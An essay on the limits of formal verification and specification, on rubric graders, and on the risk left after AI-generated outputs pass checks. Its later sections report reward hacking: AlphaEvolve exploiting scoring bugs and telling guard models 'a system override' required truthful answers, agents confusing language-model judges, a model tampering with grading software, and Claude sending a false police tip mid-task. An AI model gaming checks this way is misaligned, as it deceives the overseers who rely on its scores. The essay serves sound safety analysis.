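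Even the lowest rows contain properties that meet all four conditions, such as valid citations in a brief. Most artifacts therefore have both specifiable and unspecifiable properties.

### Vague terms, contested values and unmodelled physics

The safety of a migraine tablet can be hard to judge because "safe" is vague, because values conflict, or because we don't know enough about how the body works. Each problem needs a different remedy.

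The word "safe" is vague. If the tablet causes a day of mild drowsiness, more data about drowsiness won't settle whether that counts as harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) raises the same difficulty about a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. A regulator can remove the vagueness with a rule, such as counting only side effects that put a patient in hospital. A verifier could apply that rule, but it would certify only that the tablet doesn't put patients in hospital, so a tablet that made every patient miserable at home would pass.

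Suppose everybody accepts the definition and the data, which show that the tablet relieves most patients and kills one in a million. People can still disagree about allowing it, because they weigh relief against a small risk of death differently. A sharper definition won't settle the disagreement, so somebody has to decide by vote, negotiation or authority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann treats such decisions as part of writing specifications. The plan calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known.

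Nobody can calculate from the molecule alone whether the tablet damages the liver, even though the question is precise and does not depend on values. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physical laws. Those facts have to come from experiments, so this is the only one of the three obstacles that more science can remove.

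Designers often get around all three by specifying something measurable that usually accompanies what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. For this reason, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* favours formal methods mainly for pure functions, which are programs whose only effect is to return a result. It expects specifications of human values, and even of mechanical engineering, to fail under unlimited optimisation. That worry is reasonable for a powerful search, though engineers rely on imperfect specifications every day without anyone searching hard for the gaps.

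### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a clear property of programs can be impossible to check automatically in every case. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. The theorem shows that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

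The essay's example is the property of always returning the square of the input. Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether any given program has this property. For any program M and input x, we can write a program N that takes a number y, runs M on x, ignores the result, and then returns y². N squares every number it receives if M stops on x, and never returns anything if M runs forever. D's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M stops on x. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs and inputs, so D cannot exist.

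Much can still be verified. It is easy to prove that the program "return y × y" squares its input. A verifier can also require a proof with each program, since checking a finished proof always ends. It will reject some correct programs, but a generator can then write another version that is easier to prove correct. The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or its behavior in its first million steps, which we can check by running it.

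Some programs behave in ways that cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The essay describes one, a machine with 1,919 control states, comparable to 100 or 200 lines of Python. Programs of this kind search for a contradiction in the axioms and stop if they find one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends, but nobody can prove that from the axioms themselves. Few users need such a program, and a verifier that requires a proof will reject it.

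Computing time is usually the more practical limit. In the worst case, verifying a program with finitely many states takes at least as many steps as there are states. A program with 300 bits of memory can have 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful proofs exploit a program's structure to avoid checking every state, as the proof about the sorting program did when it covered lists of every length. Rice's theorem therefore bears on whether a check is feasible. It assumes that the property is precise, so it doesn't explain why ease of use or fairness is hard to specify.

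### How far the boundary can move

The boundary has moved before. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade by letting engineers calculate what earlier builders had judged by experience.

AI may now move this boundary much faster, because models can write proofs and draft specifications with a small fraction of the effort this used to take. Users don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, or even any single proof checker. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, tells Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that they can export a proof to other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using models to criticise a draft specification and to look for cases that one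 candidate specification accepts and another rejects. Comparing drafts of the sorting specification with and without the rearrangement clause would have immediately revealed the empty list as such a case.

Writing a formal specification also exposes hidden assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything, the designer has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the machine can run out of memory, and which operations no other operation may interrupt. Tolmach and Klaus also report that Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software libraries. This led to 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs, some of which depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. Those fixes are useful even if nobody proves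 the library correct.

Writing rules in a formal language could also expose gaps outside software. A ministry that did this for child benefit would have to decide what happens when separated parents share custody equally, and it would discover the gap before refusing anyone's claim. But formalizing the rules would not settle which parent should get the money. Easily produced proofs and draft specifications help most with expressing a property and making it practical to check, and hardly at all with resolving disagreements about values.

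Keles shares the optimism about AI-written proofs but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified". Keles argues that the accurate phrase is "formally verifying X properties of Y". A person can check a bug report directly, but judging what a proof is worth requires examining its definitions and its model of the machine. Keles says peer review and researchers' concern for their reputations used to provide that scrutiny, and guesses that AI has since increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold.

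This boundary can move. AI can help prove more properties of a given system, and those additional proofs are useful. But no list of proved properties fully describes the system, because a specification can be complete only relative to an observation model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that progress on tasks with easily verified results carries over to open-ended ones, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. One plausible explanation is that developers can train a model with automatic rewards wherever a checker exists, and no checker exists for whether research is worth publishing.

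The result is evidence about what agents can do, but only indirect evidence about what people can specify. The reviewers easily judged the papers without a formal definition of good research. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat the test with newer models, and they don't regard the difficult domains as closed. They answer the objection that slow clinical trials will hold up AI-designed medicines by saying that the next question is how to make testing faster, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations.

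### Graders that apply written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader, often a language model, applies one at a time. It is more definite than a general impression but less so than a formal specification. A rubric for a legal brief might ask whether the brief answers the opponent's main precedent. Nobody has to define "answers" in formal logic, but the verdict depends on how the grader reads the word. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on an eight-level scale and place text interpreted by a black-box AI system third from the bottom, just above a panel of people judging by intuition.

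Tests from 2025 suggest that model graders are useful but fallible. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, and their work is graded on 8,316 separate requirements. The best automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human graders. Wrongful passes and wrongful failures both lower this score, and 1 means perfect agreement. In HealthBench, also from OpenAI, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. The model that applied them agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Where doctors disagree about a criterion, a grader has no settled verdict to match, so better models can't remove all of the remaining error.

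Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 result in which language models wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some of the specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. If, for example, 40 of 100 specifications were faulty, and a judge passed all 60 good ones and 10 of the 40 faulty ones, then 10 of the 70 that passed would be faulty.

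Small error rates also add up over a long rubric. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of judging all 20 criteria correctly. This matters more when every criterion must pass than when scores are averaged, because errors partly cancel in an average.

A grader's errors matter more when the generator searches for whatever the grader accepts. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that model graders sometimes accepted answers consisting of a single colon or a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". Those graders were comparing answers with a reference solution, which ought to be easier than judging a brief. A high rubric score is therefore better evidence about work whose author never trained on the grader. Rubrics extend checking into domains that formal logic can't reach, but the grader still has to make the hard judgements,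 because criteria such as "the advice is safe" remain vague.

### Specifying safety itself

Dalrymple and colleagues want to go much further and specify the safety of AI systems in the physical world. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The world model takes the place of the environment assumptions in Jackson's relation, and allows the specification to cover outcomes, such as an injury, as well as outputs, such as a steering command.

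One of their examples is a self-driving car whose specification is a "rulebook" of partly ranked rules. For instance, avoiding a pedestrian might outrank staying in lane, so the car could cross a line to avoid hitting someone. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including other road users, the weather and the car's own components. Experts write some parts of the model, and other parts come from data. During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, perhaps because snow has covered the road markings, a backup system takes control. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees only a core set of the rules.

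The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 96% for an hour of driving and 70% for ten hours. A car maker would need a far smaller ε. The value of ε has to come from observing the world, because no proof can supply it.

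### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term. Existing proofs concern programs, but outcomes in the world also depend on many other things. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their check proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%.

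Dickson's main example is DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that verifies that any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks a precise prediction of what a new virus does would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping only a millionth of a human brain.

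Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It could contain a hardware trojan, for example. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but not to make the project succeed soon, because the main difficulty is modelling and specification, where decades of expert work have not been enough.

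A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the paper's. The paper supports both readings. In one passage, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which requires comparing sequences with a list but not simulating bodies. In their longer DNA example, they propose rejecting any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that. The narrow version is feasible, but it has the same weakness as the screening programs that missed redesigned proteins.

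Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they write, and can allow for many possible human behaviours without predicting which one will occur. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it by trial and error, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might produce. Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them.

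*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, objects that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than formal tools can usefully analyse. The proposal partly avoids this problem because the verifier may check each output rather than the model. A short plan for running a water pump could be checkable even if the model that wrote it isn't. The talk also objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated, and this applies to the plan too.

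### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme around these ideas, and it began in mid-2024. The original aim was to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

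The plan has since changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI models. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

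The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a rolling call for cybersecurity proposals and several active theory projects, including one on certifying AI agents in the world. Existing cyber-physical projects will run to their scheduled end.

The programme has moved towards cybersecurity, which meets the four conditions much better than a power grid does. The move doesn't vindicate Dickson, because ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not to a failed attempt to model the physical world. Ammann also still plans to expand into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

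Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. A proof could establish that the firewall lets through only commands from authorised senders. Predicting whether an authorised command to open a sluice gate would flood a village would still require a model of the river.

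## How much of creativity's risk remains after outputs pass

People can use an inventive generator without trusting it if a verifier checks everything it proposes, but this removes only part of the risk. Four kinds of harm are possible:

- **Wrong outputs:** the artifact violates its specification.
- **Hidden defects:** the artifact satisfies its specification but has a harmful property that the specification doesn't mention.
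- **Harm during the search:** the generator does damage before there is a finished artifact to check.
- **Misuse:** the artifact is sound, and somebody uses it to do harm.

A sound verifier prevents the harm from wrong outputs, as long as nobody uses what it rejects, while a test suite prevents only some of that harm. Neither prevents misuse, since a fast factoring method passes the check no matter who uses it. Checking the final output also cannot prevent harm during the search. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in the middle of a task, so checking the finished work could not have stopped it. Hidden defects and misuse together make up the residual risk, which is the expected harm from artifacts that the verifier has accepted.

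### An illustrative ledger

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 programs. The verifier correctly rejects 300 that violate the specification and accepts the other 700, of which 2%, or 14, have a hidden defect. The developers then widen the search to include stranger programs. The verifier still rejects 300 and accepts 700, but now 10% of the accepted programs, or 70, have a hidden defect. The rejection rate is still 30%, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the increase.

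The expected harm from hidden defects is

accepted artifacts × share with a hidden defect × average harm per defect

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Case | Rejected | Accepted | Share with a hidden defect | Hidden defects | Harm per defect | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | 300 | 700 | 2% | 14 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Wide search | 300 | 700 | 10% | 70 | $1,000 | $70,000 |
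| Wide search, costly failures | 990 | 10 | 10% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last case, the verifier rejects 99% of proposals, but total harm is the highest because a single failure does so much damage. A high rejection rate mostly reflects how many bad proposals the generator made.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a related problem, in which a language model keeps writing programs until one passes an imperfect test suite. Suppose that on each attempt at a task, a model has a 30% chance of writing a correct program and a 3% chance of writing a wrong one that passes. One in 11 accepted programs will then be wrong, however many attempts the model gets, because more attempts produce more accepted programs of both kinds. For a weaker model with a 5% chance of writing a correct program and the same 3% chance of writing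 a wrong one that passes, three in eight accepted programs will be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### The argument from novelty

The ledger is based on the assumption that a wider search raises the share of hidden defects. We can expect this because familiar solutions meet many requirements that nobody writes down. A programmer who writes a sorting routine won't make it delete the user's files, and will normally write something a colleague can read. Programmers learned these habits from teachers, colleagues and earlier failures, so their usual solutions tend to have the expected properties even if the specification omits them. An unfamiliar solution has no such history, and may meet the written requirements but break the unwritten ones.

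Some unfamiliar solutions will be safer than the usual ones, and a language model trained on human code picks up many human habits. The argument also combines the effect of unfamiliarity with that of selecting for high scores, which can favour a defect. These two effects can occur separately.

Jessica Taylor's proposed "quantilizer" limits the effect of selection. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. The quantilizer ranks a trusted source's proposals by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. This makes no proposal more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If 0.2% of the source's proposals have a hidden defect, picking from the top 10% can raise that to at most 2%,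 and picking from the top 1% to at most 20%. The limit is useful only if the source's defect rate is low, which nobody could assume of a search that starts from random circuits.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

Adrian Thompson (1996) ran such a search in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire, and limited the search to a corner of 100 cells, with no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts around 100,000 times longer, and many people had thought the task impossible.

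A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. The search began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It then combined and altered the better strings to make the next 50. After 5,000 rounds, or two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Only 32 cells contributed to the result. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They may have acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects on their neighbours.

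The circuit had hidden weaknesses. During the search, the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C. At 43°C or 23.5°C, the output flickered for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the same design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand the design. Those restrictions rule out the effects that Thompson's circuit used. They also help a conventional design work on any chip of the same type, whether or not the specification requires this. The experiment therefore supports the argument from novelty, but one circuit can't show how common such weaknesses are.

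The weaknesses were also mild, and Thompson knew where to look for them. After 100 more rounds in the new position, the search recovered perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit tied to one chip would score badly. Thompson could also let the search try any configuration without harming the chip, because the chip's internal connections run in one direction only and no configuration can join two outputs.

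### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell reported a failure that would have been much harder to foresee. Layzell wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise, to give the search a starting point.

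Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers and those signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of the test. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it to ground.

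An engineer might have thought to include a temperature range in the specification, but probably not the soldering iron. A physical artifact can make use of anything in the room. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to decide in advance what a simulated circuit can respond to.

However, a search can exploit errors in a simulation's program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolving programs and designs, mentions hidden bugs that such searches revealed. The organisers asked for surprising stories, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens.

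### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring

A language model writes AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so AlphaEvolve tests whether human habits protect a search from such results. They did not protect it from faults in the scoring. The first problem tried in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and got an impossibly high score.

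In *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, describes another loophole. The mathematicians wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place.

The prompt for a tiling problem specified a method that works on square grids of every size, but the team scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 or 49. One program was optimal for all of those sizes but unreliable for the rest. In a logic puzzle with three guards, cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always win the $110 prize, but the guards misunderstood them, so winnings averaged only $83. After many rewordings, it reached $110 by telling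 the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully.

These cases are better evidence for selection than for unfamiliarity. The search kept an irregular function only for the error it caused in the score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one such program can ruin a run, because its inflated score makes it the parent of many later candidates. Vesper, the system the paper presents, has a separate AI agent read every program that passes and keeps suspected cheats from becoming parents.

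The loopholes did little damage, because a mathematician who sees an impossible score can discard it and rewrite the scoring program, and the gains were considerable. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another member of the team, said that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of these results, while the team took a day or two. When each defect does so little harm, even a high share of defects can be acceptable.

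### Closing loopholes one by one

Later users of AlphaEvolve had the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. An AI critic reviewed each scoring program beforehand for known weaknesses and caught the common ones, but new ones kept appearing. One candidate program created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. A participant said that when the search seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating".

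Individual loopholes are often easy to close once found. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained against a language-model judge learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the judge into passing them. A general check on style stopped this. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, attacked its own verifiers before using them and added a check for every attack that worked. For example, one task is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. If every test program were supposed to run to the end, an interpreter that ignored all errors could pass, so the tests include some programs that must stop with an error.

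Researchers draw different conclusions from this record about how much risk remains.

### Accepting a proof from a stranger

The most optimistic view is that verification removes most of the risk in closed domains such as mathematics. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* comes close to this view, saying that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof a computer can confirm by itself or an expert to certify the result. Kleppmann's argument that hallucinated proofs do no harm also supports this view.

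The best case for this view is that a theorem's user mainly wants to know whether the statement is true, and an ugly or incomprehensible proof establishes that as well as an elegant one. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter either, because the checker goes through the same steps. AlphaEvolve, for instance, found a new family of small sets that contain a line in every direction in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. A second AI system derived a formula for their size and an informal proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean. Nobody had to trust any of the three systems. The proof for the four-dimensional version was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. That was in 2025, and Lean proofs have since grown far longer, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

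Once a checker has confirmed a proof, people can discard the proof and keep the theorem. Users of a verified program have to run it to get its correct outputs, so anything else it does still affects them. The proofs in lean-zip held up under attack, but its users were still exposed to a crash in the unverified archive parser.

A recipient can therefore safely accept a machine-checked proof from an untrusted source if they have read the formal statement, have looked for unexpected axioms, and trust the checker, though misuse is still possible.

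### Moving the risk into the specification

A second view, which applies to programs and designs as well as theorems, is that the risk moves into the specification, where it is smaller and easier to inspect. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Tao's account of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that fits around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A scoring program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments may let it pass through a wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa and found a new design for a three-dimensional version.

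This repair works against candidates that nobody has thought of, because it requires a proof about the whole movement instead of a search for known tricks. It also has to be done only once, however many candidates follow. A specification can be far shorter than the proof that depends on it, as in *AlphaProof Code*.

Reading a specification is a poor way to discover what is missing from it. Layzell's scoring formula fits on a few lines, but a reader would not guess from it that a circuit could score well by acting as a radio. Tao was working on mathematical problems with exact definitions, and still writes that designing a verifier without loopholes takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort".

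Readable outputs, unlike Thompson's circuit, give people another chance to notice what the specification omitted. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and counts engineers' ability to read and debug the code as an advantage.

### A verifier that has to keep up

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, is more pessimistic. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. Every check only approximates what people want, and training a model against the check rewards it for exploiting the difference. A stronger model will find differences that a weaker one missed, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier.

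The team examined how one of its models behaved while training on programming tasks, after removing many known loopholes. The model solved 60.0% of the tasks. Attempts that tampered with the grading software succeeded only 41.5% of the time, while those that looked up a ready-made solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. The model looked up solutions in only 4.3% of its attempts. These are correlations, and the model may have tampered more often when a task was hard. Still, they fit the team's argument that one can't remove every shortcut in advance, because some depend on how the model searches for information.

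The same work gives good evidence that repairs work. The team filtered out badly specified tasks and began to monitor how the model reached its solutions, as well as whether they passed. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are percentages of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and a developer who looked only at that total would have thought the repairs had failed. The share of cheats among accepted solutions fell from 42% to under 1%, though this presumably counts only the cheating that the researchers could detect.

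### Evidence that could decide between them

The Qwen Team's before-and-after figures measure the effect of a repair and don't show that the remaining risk grows from weaker models to stronger ones. Stroebl and colleagues compared models on the same tests and found that wrong programs passed less often with the more accurate models. So on fixed tasks, the remaining share of errors can fall as capability rises.

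But people give better models harder work. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking of mathematical answers. Solutions that wrongly passed the automatic check were more common on harder problems, and generating more solutions did not get rid of them. Neither result covers a model trained against the check it has to pass, which is the case that worries the Qwen Team most.

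A better experiment would keep the tasks and the verifier fixed and compare weaker with stronger generators, before and after training against that verifier. If the optimists about closed domains are right, hidden defects in machine-checked proofs should stay near zero however capable the generator is. If the risk now lies in the specification, most defects should come from a few missing clauses, and adding those clauses should also work against the next generator. If the Qwen Team is right, each repair should become less effective as generators improve.

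To estimate the number of defects, people would have to examine a random sample of accepted artifacts without relying on the original verifier. The sample can be small. In the ledger, 100 of the 700 accepted programs would contain on average two hidden defects after the narrow search and ten after the wide one. The chance of finding none would be about 11% after the narrow search and almost zero after the wide one. These figures assume that the examiners recognise every defect they see. Layzell's radios had scored well as oscillators, and were discovered only when somebody looked at the output on an oscilloscope.
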